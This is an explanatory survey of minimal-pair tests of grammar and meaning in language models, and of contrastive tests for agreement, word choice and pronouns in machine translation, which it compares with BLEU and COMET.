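This doesn't rule out familiar sequences of small grammatical words, which White and Arase left unchanged. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like "ever" that normally need a negation or something similar before them, in several languages. The best predictor of whether its 14 models passed was whether simple counts of short word sequences could solve the pairs, regardless of language, model size or training method. A high score on polarity items may therefore require little more than remembering short word sequences.

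### Beyond English

Researchers have made sets like BLiMP for Chinese, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and other languages, and one version presents English pairs as speech. The broadest is *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. A program built the pairs from sentences with labelled grammar and from lists of word forms. They test only whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender. The set tests subject-verb agreement in number in 90 of the languages, and subject-participle agreement in person in three. It leans towards Indo-European languages, which have more labelled sentences and more agreement of this kind.

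*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls minimal-pair tests of grammar fairly simple and cites an average score of 95.8% across European languages for models with only 125 million parameters. However, models have scored as low as 17% on long-range dependencies in a Japanese set. The same paper found no suitable set for Indonesian, where some of the existing pairs test plausibility instead of grammar.

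A minimal-pair set built for one language can test more of its grammar than a multilingual set does. MultiBLiMP has 2,056 Romanian pairs, but they are all about agreement, and no native speakers checked them. The Romanian set by Popa and colleagues goes beyond agreement to contrasts that English lacks. Romanian requires a double negative, for example, so "Nobody came" is *Nimeni nu a venit*, literally "nobody not has come". Romanian also marks some objects with the word *pe*, and speakers can leave out subject pronouns.

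| Model | MultiBLiMP, Romanian pairs | Romanian set, hand-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERT (Romanian only) | 98% | 92% |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian only) | 95% | 90% |
| EuroLLM-9B (multilingual) | 96% | 82% |
| Salamandra-7B (multilingual) | 94% | 82% |

The four models have nearly the same scores on agreement. On the wider set, native speakers score 96%, and the two multilingual models score 8 to 10 points lower than the Romanian ones, even though one of the Romanian models, RoGPT2, has only 124 million parameters. A developer who looked only at MultiBLiMP would miss this gap.

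Beauchemin and colleagues found that accuracy on Quebec French rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, up to about 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on English BLiMP shows no such trend. Perhaps models see so much English in training that even small ones learn the grammar that sentence probabilities can reveal, while larger models still do better in French.

### Can probability reveal grammar?

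All these scores depend on the assumption that a higher probability for the correct sentence is evidence of grammatical knowledge. Some linguists reject this assumption. The dispute grew out of a 2023 study in which Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical. The answers were often wrong, changed when the question was repeated, and leaned towards "yes".

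*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences in each minimal pair. Two OpenAI models scored at or near 100% on every construction except clauses nested inside each other, where people also did worse than chance. People were more likely to call a sentence grammatical the more probable it was relative to its partner.

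Leivada and her colleagues replied that comparing paired sentences held models to a lower standard than people, who can judge a sentence on its own. If probability revealed grammar, one threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) accepts pairs where probability and acceptability roughly agree, but calls the criterion "extremely lenient". A model passes even if the difference in probability within a pair is tiny and some ungrammatical sentences get more probability than unrelated grammatical ones.

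Hu and colleagues answer that even a perfect grasp of grammar would produce no such threshold, and their formula for messages and errors shows why. Errors have a small probability ε, so a correct sentence is roughly as probable as its message *m*:

log P(correct) ≈ log P(m)

The foil arises when a speaker with the same message makes one error. Its probability is lower by a factor that depends on how rare errors are:

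log P(foil) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here A corrects for the number of different errors a speaker could make and for other messages that the foil might express. Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the message term, log P(m), and leaves only the penalty for the error. The message terms of two unrelated sentences do not cancel, because their messages differ.

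Their example about the moon shows the difference. The probabilities in the table are invented, and an error costs a factor of 1,000.

| Sentence | Probability of the message | Errors | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| The moon emerge | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1 billion |
| The moons emerge | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |

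"The moon emerges" is 1,000 times as probable as its ungrammatical foil, "The moon emerge". But "The moon emerge" is ten times as probable as the correct "The moons emerge", and GPT-2 ranks these two in the same order. Any threshold low enough to accept "The moons emerge" would therefore also accept "The moon emerge". In general, an ungrammatical sentence outscores an unrelated grammatical one if its message is more probable by a larger factor than the error lowers its probability, and messages vary enormously in probability.

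Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language. The account predicts that the probability of the ungrammatical sentence in a pair rises and falls with that of the grammatical one. The two probabilities were correlated, and the correlation weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. If probability depended only on grammar, all the ungrammatical sentences would get about the same tiny probability.

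They also predicted that the gap in probability would correlate with the gap in human ratings. They tested this on English examples from a linguistics journal and Chinese examples from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence on its own from 1 to 7. The gaps correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear trend.

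The remaining prediction was that the scores of good and bad sentences would overlap when the sentences were not paired, and they did. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random good sentence outscores a random bad one, was at most 0.75 with every scoring method, compared with about 80% accuracy on matched pairs. An area of 1 would mean that a threshold could separate good from bad sentences perfectly, and 0.5 that it could not separate them at all.

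So both sides agree that no threshold works. The overlap alone can't settle the dispute, since a model with a poor grasp of grammar would also produce it. The pattern within pairs is better evidence for Hu and colleagues, because their account predicts it and a model that simply lacked grammar would not produce it. They also argue that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube, because a fair test should suit whatever takes it.

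The critics' next objection was that a gap in probability has many possible causes. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compare the usual reasoning to inferring too much salt from a diner's look of disgust. If every bad dish in the experiment is too salty, the inference always works, but too much oregano would produce the same look. They took 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways:

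- "cold beer", which is fine but less common
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but odd
- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but makes no sense, since nobody can drink a laptop

Across eight models, the nonsensical endings consistently lowered probability more than the ungrammatical "water cold" did, and the odd endings lowered it by a similar amount. If probability were a reliable sign of grammar, "water cold" should have caused the largest drop.

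Hu and colleagues' account predicts this result, because hardly anyone wants to say that John craved laptops. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the use of matched pairs, but it does show that a large gap in probability is not by itself a sign of a grammatical error. The tester has to know beforehand that the two sentences mean the same thing, because this can't be determined from the model's scores.

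### Grammar inside the network

A model may also represent grammar separately from probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for such a representation in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from existing text collections and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal numbers for a sentence, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The training data included no human judgments about grammar.

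The probe scores one sentence at a time, as the critics had asked. It separated good from bad English sentences better than probability did, whether or not the sentences were paired. It also worked in languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma 2 9B, the area under the curve for Swedish sentences was 0.83 with the probe and 0.66 with probability, and accuracy on Chinese pairs was 75% with the probe and 62% with probability. Probability was slightly better on Dutch pairs, at 86% against 84%.

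When both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, the probe did worse than probability. This suggests that the probe responds mainly to grammar, while probability reflects both grammar and meaning. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, and adding probability as an extra input did not consistently improve results. In related work, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examined seven models and found that the same internal units serve different kinds of agreement.

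These findings count against the claim that language models don't represent the distinction between likely and grammatical. They don't show that the models use the distinction to predict words, because a classifier can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. The probe also doesn't supply the threshold the critics wanted, since even an area of 0.83 leaves considerable overlap.

### From form to meaning

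Minimal pairs can also test meaning directly. Both sentences are grammatical, but one describes something more plausible than the other. Earlier work found that models reliably give "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) show in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that this preference is fragile. Their models, which included Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer". An explorer is unlikely to hand out parking tickets and a brake cannot, but brakes are more closely related to cars. When the impossible word fit the topic and the possible one did not, every model they tested did worse than chance.

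Oba and Sugawara's CxMP tests whether language models understand what grammatical constructions mean. Each of its 43,000 items has a sentence followed by one of two statements about it, one correct and one incorrect. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", the correct statement is "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna", and the incorrect one names Nancy instead. The test covers nine constructions, including those in "The harder you work, the stronger you become" and "kicked at the ball", which leaves open whether the kick landed. GPT-5 wrote the sentences, and native speakers checked 896 items. The majority chose the intended statement in 96.7% of these items, but in only 67.9% of the "kicked at" items, so scores on that construction are less reliable.

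Most items also come in a version with the two people swapped. If a model always names Gianna because she appears first, or because the name fits the verb, it gets one version right and the other wrong.

Small models trained on about as much text as a child encounters scored near 50%. In Pythia, a family of ten models of increasing size, accuracy on most constructions began to rise at about 1.4 billion parameters, while accuracy on "let alone" improved much only in the largest models. The OLMo 2 models' BLiMP scores flattened after 50 billion tokens, but their CxMP scores kept improving until the end of training. Partway through, the models relied increasingly on shortcuts, such as choosing the same name in both versions, then relied on them less as accuracy rose. A flat BLiMP score therefore doesn't mean that a model has stopped learning about language.

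Oba and Sugawara also replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones, leaving only the structure and a few small words. In a 2006 experiment, people could infer much of the meaning of sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did much worse on the invented words than on real ones, though it stayed slightly above chance, so most of its success on the real sentences must have come from the words themselves. Oba and Sugawara caution that testing with such strange sentences may underestimate the model's ability, and they did not test GPT-5 on them.

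## Errors in machine translation: agreement, pronouns and word choice

A translation can be good German and still be wrong, because it also has to match the source sentence and the sentences before it. Minimal pairs for translation therefore include a source sentence, and some also include earlier sentences. Researchers have usually published BLEU scores for the same systems, so readers can see which differences BLEU missed.

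### Agreement, negation and names in LingEval97

Around 2016, developers disagreed about whether translation systems should output subwords (words or pieces of words) or single characters. Supporters of character systems pointed out that these systems matched the BLEU scores of subword systems on long sentences, and concluded that their translations were just as coherent. Sennrich doubted that BLEU could show this. A sentence has many more characters than subwords, so a character system must retain whether the subject is singular or plural over many more steps before it reaches the verb. A verb with the wrong ending lowers the BLEU score only slightly.

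The pairs in his test set, LingEval97, come from 22,191 English sentences in WMT's news tests and their German translations. The rules for creating the foils change an article's gender only where its case and number are unambiguous, because an accidental case error would be easy to notice from the neighbouring words.

The table compares three systems that Sennrich trained on the same data. The last column shows the system that ranked first at WMT 2016, which generated subwords and was trained on additional data. All figures except BLEU are contrastive accuracy.

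| Test | Change in the foil | Subwords | Subwords in, characters out | Characters | First at WMT 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2016 news | | 26.7 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 34.2 |
| Article and noun | Gender of "the" | 95.6% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| Subject and verb | Number of the verb | 93.4% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 96.6% |
| Verb particle | Particle that never occurs with the verb | 91.1% | 88.0% | 86.7% | 96.1% |
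| Negation added | Extra "not", "no" or "un-" | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Negation removed | Missing "not", "no" or "un-" | 91.5% | 88.4% | 89.3% | 92.7% |
| Unfamiliar names | Two letters swapped | 96.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.4% |

The three systems that Sennrich trained were within 0.7 BLEU points of one another, but the two that output characters made fewer than half as many errors on names as the subword system. They did worse on agreement and verb particles, and the gap widened as the distance between the related words grew. When subject and verb were adjacent, the subword system chose the right verb in 95.2% of pairs and one of the character systems did so in 94.5%. With more than 15 words between them, the figures were 90.7% and 82.3%, so the character system made nearly twice as many errors.

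The WMT winner scored at least 7.5 BLEU points higher than the other systems but handled names worse than the character-level systems did.

All four systems were worse at detecting a missing negation than an added one. When the foil lacked the prefix *un-*, the two systems that output characters scored it above the correct translation in about a fifth of the pairs, and the subword system did so in 13.5%. These results are dated because all four systems were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and were soon replaced by the Transformer.

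### Three architectures compared

By 2018, developers were choosing between three kinds of network. A recurrent network takes ten steps to pass information to a word ten places later. A convolutional network takes fewer steps because it combines small windows of neighbouring words and then combines the results. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, connects every word directly to every other. Developers of convolutional and Transformer translators had argued that these shorter paths help a network learn relations between distant words.

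In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested this argument on the subject-verb pairs in LingEval97 that are more than ten words apart. They also tested word choice with ContraWSD, a set of about 7,200 German-English items built around ambiguous nouns. The German *Schlange*, for example, can mean a snake or a line of people. Each foil replaces the correct English word with a translation of one of the noun's other meanings. Items have 3.5 foils on average, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time.

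| Architecture | BLEU, English-German | Distant agreement | BLEU, German-English | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 25.1 | 95.1% | 30.1 | 84.0% |
| Convolutional | 25.2 | 84.9% | 30.4 | 82.3% |
| Transformer | 27.5 | 97.1% | 33.7 | 90.3% |

The recurrent and convolutional systems had almost the same BLEU score for English-to-German translation, but the convolutional one made three times as many errors in agreement between distant words. Widening its windows raised agreement accuracy to 91.3% but lowered its BLEU score from 25.2 to 24.6. A developer tuning for BLEU would have kept the version that was worse at agreement.

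The results did not support the argument about short paths. The Transformer was slightly more accurate than the recurrent network on agreement between distant words, but a stronger recurrent design reached 96.3% and did at least as well as the Transformer when 13 or more words separated the two. The Transformer was clearly better at word choice. Tang and colleagues concluded that its higher BLEU scores came from extracting meaning well rather than from linking distant words.

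They later weakened that conclusion after retraining the three architectures with as many of the same components as possible, since Transformers also differ from older networks in several smaller ways. The recurrent system rose to 88.1% on word choice and the Transformer scored 89.1%, so most of the earlier gap had come from those other components. The convolutional system stayed at 85.0% on distant agreement, although its BLEU score had risen to 26.6.

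BLEU and word-choice accuracy could also rank systems in opposite orders. A 2017 University of Edinburgh system beat the original Transformer on BLEU, 35.1 to 33.7, but scored lower on word choice, 87.9% to 90.3%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Edinburgh system's 10 million machine-made training examples in the style of news, which helped more on the news articles used for BLEU than on ContraWSD, whose sentences come from many kinds of text.

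### Pronouns that only context can settle

English uses "it" for almost any object, whereas a German pronoun takes the grammatical gender of the noun it stands for. A bat is *eine Fledermaus*, which is feminine, so "It could get tangled in your hair" becomes *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*. The sentence would begin with *Er* for a masculine noun and *Es* for a neuter one. All three versions are grammatical German, and the English sentence alone does not determine which is right.

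When "it" refers to a noun in an earlier sentence, a system that translates one sentence at a time lacks the information to choose the right German pronoun. Most systems still worked that way in 2018, and their training data favoured *es*. In the data for that year's experiments, "it" corresponded to *es* 33% of the time, to *sie* 8% and to *er* 6%.

Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, built ContraPro to measure how well systems translate "it" into German. A program searched English and German film subtitles for sentences in which "it" matched *er*, *sie* or *es*. Other programs traced each pronoun back to its noun, and the researchers kept an example only if the nouns also matched. They then drew 4,000 examples for each German pronoun, 12,000 in all.

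Each example has two foils, one for each of the other pronouns. The model passes only if it scores the correct translation above both, so chance level is one in three. If the sentence also contains a word like "its", the foil changes that word to match the new pronoun, because a system could easily reject an ungrammatical foil without knowing the noun. In 7,075 examples, the noun is in the sentence before the one containing the pronoun. In 2,400, it is in the same sentence as the pronoun, so a system can pass without seeing any earlier sentences.

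The table shows five recurrent systems. An encoder is the part of a translation system that reads the source text. The BLEU scores are for each system's own translations, first of news articles and then of the ContraPro sentences.

| System | Earlier text available | BLEU, 2017 news | BLEU, ContraPro | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | None | 23.0 | 19.4 | 44% |
| Second encoder | Previous English sentence | 23.5 | 18.9 | 43% |
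| Two sentences joined | Previous sentence in both languages | 23.8 | 20.2 | 53% |
| Second encoder, translating both sentences | Previous sentence in both languages | 23.8 | 19.2 | 55% |
| The same, with word vectors shared between encoders | Previous sentence in both languages | 24.2 | 20.1 | 60% |

The best system's pronoun accuracy was 16 points higher than the single-sentence system's, and its BLEU score on news was 1.2 points higher. When the noun was one sentence back, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 38% for the single-sentence system. Adding a second encoder for the previous English sentence did not help. This makes sense because the pronoun's gender depends on the German noun, and the system with the second encoder never received the German text before the pronoun.

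The single-sentence system passed 85% of the examples that called for *es*, 31% for *sie* and 17% for *er*. Its accuracy rose to 67% when the noun was more than three sentences back, although it had no access to those sentences. This is because *es*, the pronoun it usually favours, is the right answer in 331 of those 442 examples. Müller and colleagues had balanced the pronouns across the whole set, but not at each distance.

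ContraPro is still in use. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) used it to test EuroLLM 1.7B, a small language model. Given the previous sentence in both languages, the model scored 83.1%, far above the best system of 2018.

They then trained a single attention head, one of the many components that control how much each token draws on other tokens, to link the pronoun to the earlier German word that determines its gender. The training examples came from ctxPro, a set made for testing generated translations. Pronoun accuracy rose by 2.7 points, well above the margin of error of about 0.7 points on 12,000 examples. On 10,000 ordinary subtitle sentences, however, BLEU went from 21.41 to 21.33 and COMET from 0.7862 to 0.7857, so neither metric reflected the improvement.

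### The same sentence in several contexts

A system can sometimes pass a ContraPro example without seeing the earlier sentences. "Is it locked?" is probably about a door, and the German word for door is feminine. Hints like this may explain why the single-sentence system scored 41% when the noun was in another sentence, rather than the one in three expected by chance.

Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, removed such hints by using each English sentence with several contexts. Their English-French set, now known as DiscEvalMT, contains items that pair two contexts with two candidate translations, each right in one context and wrong in the other. In one item, "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you" follows a remark about flies. The French for "it" has to be *la* if "flies" was translated as the feminine *mouches*, and *le* if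 it was translated as the masculine *moucherons*.

The item has two further contexts, in which the earlier translation wrongly turns the flies into spiders (feminine) or butterflies (masculine). The pronoun should still agree with the noun used in that translation, so a system that has only learned that flies are usually *mouches* will fail some contexts.

There are 50 such sentences with four contexts each, making 200 pairs. As with other two-by-two items, a system that ignores the context is right exactly half the time. The single-sentence system in the study passed 80% of the masculine pairs and 20% of the feminine ones, or 50% overall.

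Another 200 pairs test word choice. "It's a little steeper than I was expecting" needs *cher* ("expensive") after a question about a price of £50 and *raide* ("steep") after a question about someone's feet. In other pairs, the translation should repeat a word already used in the French text. If "crazy" was translated as *dingue* in the previous sentence, the next should also use *dingue* rather than its synonym *fou*.

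In the table, BLEU is the average over film subtitles from four genres.

| System | BLEU | Pronouns | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 25.2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Second encoder for the previous English sentence | 25.7 | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Two sentences joined, translating both | 25.8 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Second encoder, translating both sentences | 26.4 | 72.5% | 57.0% |

The second and third systems have nearly the same BLEU score, but only the third used the context to choose pronouns. The second encoder raised BLEU by half a point, which looked like progress on context when judged by BLEU alone. The best result on word choice is less certain than the one on pronouns. With 200 pairs, 57.0% has a margin of error of about seven points, so its lower end is close to the 50% of a system without context.

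DiscEvalMT is small and hand-written, which Müller and colleagues say makes it hard to compare systems with confidence. They also object that its pronoun examples don't test whether a system can use more than one earlier sentence. ContraPro has 60 times as many pronoun examples, but a program selected them and may have misidentified some of the nouns that the pronouns refer to.

### Large language models on DiscEvalMT

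Large language models need no second encoder, because a user can put the earlier sentences into the prompt. In *Beyond the Sentence*, a survey of this approach, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2025) report that longer context improved GPT-3.5's translations. They also describe a study in which models did poorly when given their own earlier translations as context, because the errors carried over. DiscEvalMT avoids this problem by supplying the French translation of the first sentence, so it is easier in that respect than translating a whole document.

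Ataee and colleagues tested 12 language models on pairs from DiscEvalMT. Each prompt contained the English sentences, the French context and both candidate translations. One version of the prompt adds step-by-step instructions. The model has to find the difference between the candidates, the English word it corresponds to, the earlier word that this English word refers to, and the French translation of that earlier word. It then has to work out the matching French word and pick the candidate that contains it.

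Half of the examples were used to develop the prompts and the other half for the final test. The table gives pronoun accuracy for both halves, with and without the steps.

| Model | Development half, without steps | Development half, with steps | Test half, without steps | Test half, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 88% | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 78% | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82% | 81% | 88% | 84% |
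| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 78% | 82% | 92% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | 68% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

GPT-4o's 97% on the test half is far above the 72.5% that Bawden and colleagues' best system reached on the full set. But it somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the test half is easier. All five models did better on it, even though the researchers had fitted their prompts to the other half. GPT-4o with the steps averages 92.5% over both halves.

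The steps helped GPT-4o on both halves and hurt GPT-4 on both. Phi-4 gained on one half and lost on the other. Each half has only 100 examples, so a change of five points may be chance. On word choice, the steps raised GPT-4o from 94% to 96% on the test half and lowered GPT-4 from 92% to 91%. The longer instructions could hurt small models. With them, Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 50% on the pronoun development half because it almost always picked the option in the same position.

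Ataee and colleagues also report 64% on the pronoun half of the test for NLLB, a translation model with 600 million parameters. Part of the gap to GPT-4o's 97% comes from the testing method. NLLB translated the sentence itself, without being given the two candidates, and the researchers took the candidate more similar to its translation as its choice. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares token vectors, and such measures often change little when only one pronoun differs. Ranking the candidates by NLLB's own probabilities, as Bawden and colleagues did with their systems, would have been fairer.

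### Would a test set full of pronouns make BLEU usable?

Pronoun errors are easy to miss in an ordinary test set because ambiguous pronouns make up only a small part of the text. This is much less of a problem if every sentence contains one. The DiscEvalMT sentences are also short, so each pronoun has a larger effect on the score.

Suppose a seven-word translation matches its reference except for a wrong pronoun in the middle. It still matches six of the seven single words, but only four of six word pairs, two of five triples and none of the four-word sequences. If every translation in a test set has seven words and this is the only kind of error, BLEU is 94.8 when 10% of the translations have the wrong pronoun and 98.4 when 3% do. A seven-point gain in pronoun accuracy would therefore raise BLEU by 3.7 points.

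Real translations also differ from the reference in many harmless ways, and those differences can again hide pronoun errors in the score. When Ataee and colleagues had the same models translate the second sentence themselves, no model scored above 54 on BLEU in the pronoun examples. They also compared how much step-by-step instructions helped each model on BLEU, COMET and two other metrics. The gains were largely consistent across metrics, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.91, which they take as evidence that the scores are reliable.

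But agreement between metrics does not show that they measure pronouns. The instructions made several weaker models translate worse in general, which would lower their scores on any metric. The metrics agreed less for the strongest models. With the steps, GPT-4o gained 5.4 points of BLEU and only 0.002 of COMET, while GPT-4 Turbo gained 4.2 points of BLEU and lost 0.008 of COMET. GPT-4 gained 3.8 points of BLEU, although similar steps had made it worse at choosing the right pronoun. Choosing a pronoun and translating are different tasks with different prompts, so GPT-4's translations could still have improved, but the BLEU gain is not evidence that it handled pronouns better.

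ContraPro is a stronger test because it is much larger and dense in pronouns. BLEU and pronoun accuracy still ranked the 2018 systems differently on its 12,000 examples. The system that joined two sentences had the highest BLEU score of the five in the table, 20.2, but was seven points behind the best on pronouns. Another system beat the single-sentence system by 11 points on pronouns but had a slightly lower BLEU score. Some of this mismatch may arise because BLEU scores translations that the system wrote, while pronoun accuracy is based on how it ranked translations it was given.

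In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) avoid that complication by grading the same translations in two ways. They had language models translate 360 short English texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Each text is about one person, such as an architect, and mentions that person repeatedly. If a translation switches from "her" to "his", a reader will think there are two people. Native speakers counted the people in the translations. As evidence that pronoun mistakes can matter a great deal, the researchers cite news reports of asylum applications that officials rejected after a translation had turned "I" into "we".

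The table averages the results over the three languages. COMET-QE is a version of COMET for quality estimation.

| Model | COMET-QE | Translations with the right number of people |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 83.4 | 78.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 82.8 | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 77.6% |

EuroLLM has the highest COMET-QE score, but readers got the number of people wrong, or could not decide, in more than a fifth of its translations, compared with 12% of Gemma's. Every text in this set depends on consistent reference to one person, so texts where these errors don't matter cannot have diluted their effect on the score. COMET-QE gave the errors too little weight.

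Aggregate metrics on dense sets are also useful for catching a model that gets pronouns right but translates badly. In *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Dhankhar, Gain and colleagues (2025) kept only sentences from European Parliament speeches in which a single "it" matched a single *er*, *sie* or *es*. They trained the 600-million-parameter NLLB model further by rewarding it for producing the same pronoun as the reference. With this reward alone, the model's average reward rose to 0.97 out of 1, but translation quality collapsed. BLEU dropped to 0.07 and COMET to 16.8, compared with 25.6 and 81.2 after ordinary training.

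When Dhankhar and colleagues added quality estimation to the reward, BLEU reached 27.0 and COMET 81.9. The metrics could therefore detect damage to the rest of the sentence that the pronoun reward had missed, but they could not show that better pronouns caused the final gain of 1.4 BLEU points. Dhankhar and colleagues note that the improved model had also received more training, and they did not measure pronoun accuracy separately. A minimal-pair test of the two models would have isolated their handling of pronouns.

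## Whether preferring the right output predicts producing it

When ContraPro tests a translation system, the system predicts each German token from the words a human subtitle translator wrote before it, whereas a system translating for a user continues its own words. If the system would have phrased the sentence differently from the start, the test measures its predictions after words it would not have written.

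This mismatch was well known, but it was unclear how much it mattered in practice. Vamvas and Sennrich measured it by testing translation systems for errors that the systems do not make.

### Testing for errors that systems do not make

They tested four hypotheses about systems that translate from English to German. The first two are deliberately implausible.

- **Vague language.** Systems overuse *Ding* ("thing"), a common stand-in for other nouns in spoken German. The foil replaces a random noun in the reference with *Ding*, so the Prague stock market falls "towards thing" instead of towards the close of trading.
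- **Hypercorrection.** Systems use the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative, as some speakers do in an effort to sound correct. The foil turns *seit dem Tag* ("since the day") into *seit des Tags*.
- **Deleted prefix.** Systems drop the negating prefix *un-*. The foil turns *unerwartet* ("unexpectedly") into *erwartet* ("expected").
- **Omitted clause.** Systems leave out part of a sentence. The foil lacks one clause of the reference.

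Both implausible errors are rare in the training data, and a translation system has no social reason to sound correct. Vamvas and Sennrich also found that systems of any quality very rarely make either error when they translate. A test that predicted what systems write should therefore give them scores close to 100%.

They trained three large Transformers on 42.9 million sentence pairs, then three small ones with about a fifth as many parameters. The small systems were distilled, meaning each learned from translations written by one of the large systems instead of by people. The small systems scored 35.7 on BLEU, against 37.3 for the large ones. The table gives contrastive accuracy for foils made from human translations and for foils made from machine translations.

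| Error in the foil | Large, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for another noun | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive for dative | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing *un-* | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

On human text, the distilled systems scored the faulty genitive higher in 8.8% of the pairs, almost twice as often as the large systems did. These are false alarms, because the systems almost never get the case wrong after such prepositions in their own translations, and the distilled systems do not do so almost twice as often as the large ones. Vamvas and Sennrich could not have recognised the false alarms from the scores alone, and did so only because they had picked errors that they knew to be almost absent.

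### Distributional discrepancy

To explain the false alarms, Vamvas and Sennrich measured how far a test set lies from what the system would write. For each source sentence, they took the system's own best translation and subtracted the score of whichever member of the pair the system preferred. Scores are mean log-probabilities per token. The average over n pairs is the distributional discrepancy:

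discrepancy = (1/n) × Σ [ score(own translation) − max( score(correct), score(foil) ) ]

A value near zero means the pairs contain text the system might well have written itself. One of their examples is the sentence "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment", scored by a distilled system.

| German text | Words for "the committee" and "the appointment" | Score |
|---|---|---|
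| System's own translation | *der Ausschuss*, *die Ernennung* | −0.09 |
| Human reference | *das Gremium*, *die Personalie* | −3.61 |
| Foil from the human reference | *das Gremium*, *die Ding* | −2.34 |
| Machine reference | *der Ausschuss*, *die Ernennung* | −0.09 |
| Foil from the machine reference | *der Ausschuss*, *die Ding* | −1.25 |

The human translator's words are good German, but the system assigns them a low probability. It scores the foil with *Ding* higher, so the pair counts as a failure, with a discrepancy of −0.09 − (−2.34) = 2.25. The system would have used neither word, and *Ding* was only the less improbable of the two. The machine reference happens to be identical to the system's own translation, so its discrepancy is zero, and the system passes easily.

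Across the four hypotheses, the distilled systems had discrepancies of 2.5 to 2.8 on human text and 0.7 to 1.1 on machine text, while the large systems had discrepancies of 1.2 to 1.3 and 0.3 to 0.4, respectively. Vamvas and Sennrich caution that the measure is better suited to comparing test sets on one system than to comparing systems, because different systems' scores are not on the same scale.

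### What machine-written references fix, and what they drop

For the machine text, Vamvas and Sennrich had four commercial services retranslate the English sentences, a quarter each. Because these translations can be wrong, they checked each one for the word being tested. If it matched the human reference, they accepted the translation. If it matched the human-based foil, they checked by hand and usually found that the human reference was wrong. When the machine had made the error, they used its translation as the foil and wrote the correct version themselves. They dropped translations that contained neither the reference's word nor the foil's.

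They published the result as DistilLingEval, which has about 39,000 pairs based on machine text and also covers four kinds of error from LingEval97. The checking cut the genitive set from 3,404 pairs to 635, the *un-* set from 408 to 180 and the subject-verb set from 31,978 to 6,701.

The lost pairs are not random. For "Why did Judah lose its land and temple?", the human translator wrote *mitsamt dem Tempel* ("along with the temple"), and a distilled system scored the faulty genitive slightly higher, −2.55 against −2.58. The commercial service wrote *und seinen Tempel* ("and its temple"), which has no preposition to get wrong, so the pair disappeared. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this loss, since a system that avoids a construction cannot make mistakes in it. But the distilled systems' rise from 78.3% to 93.9% on *un-* could come from more familiar wording or from the removal of more than half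 the sentences, and separating the two would require scores on the remaining 180 human-based pairs. The clause set lost only 79 of its 1,104 pairs, so most of its rise from 71.3% to 86.3% probably comes from the wording.

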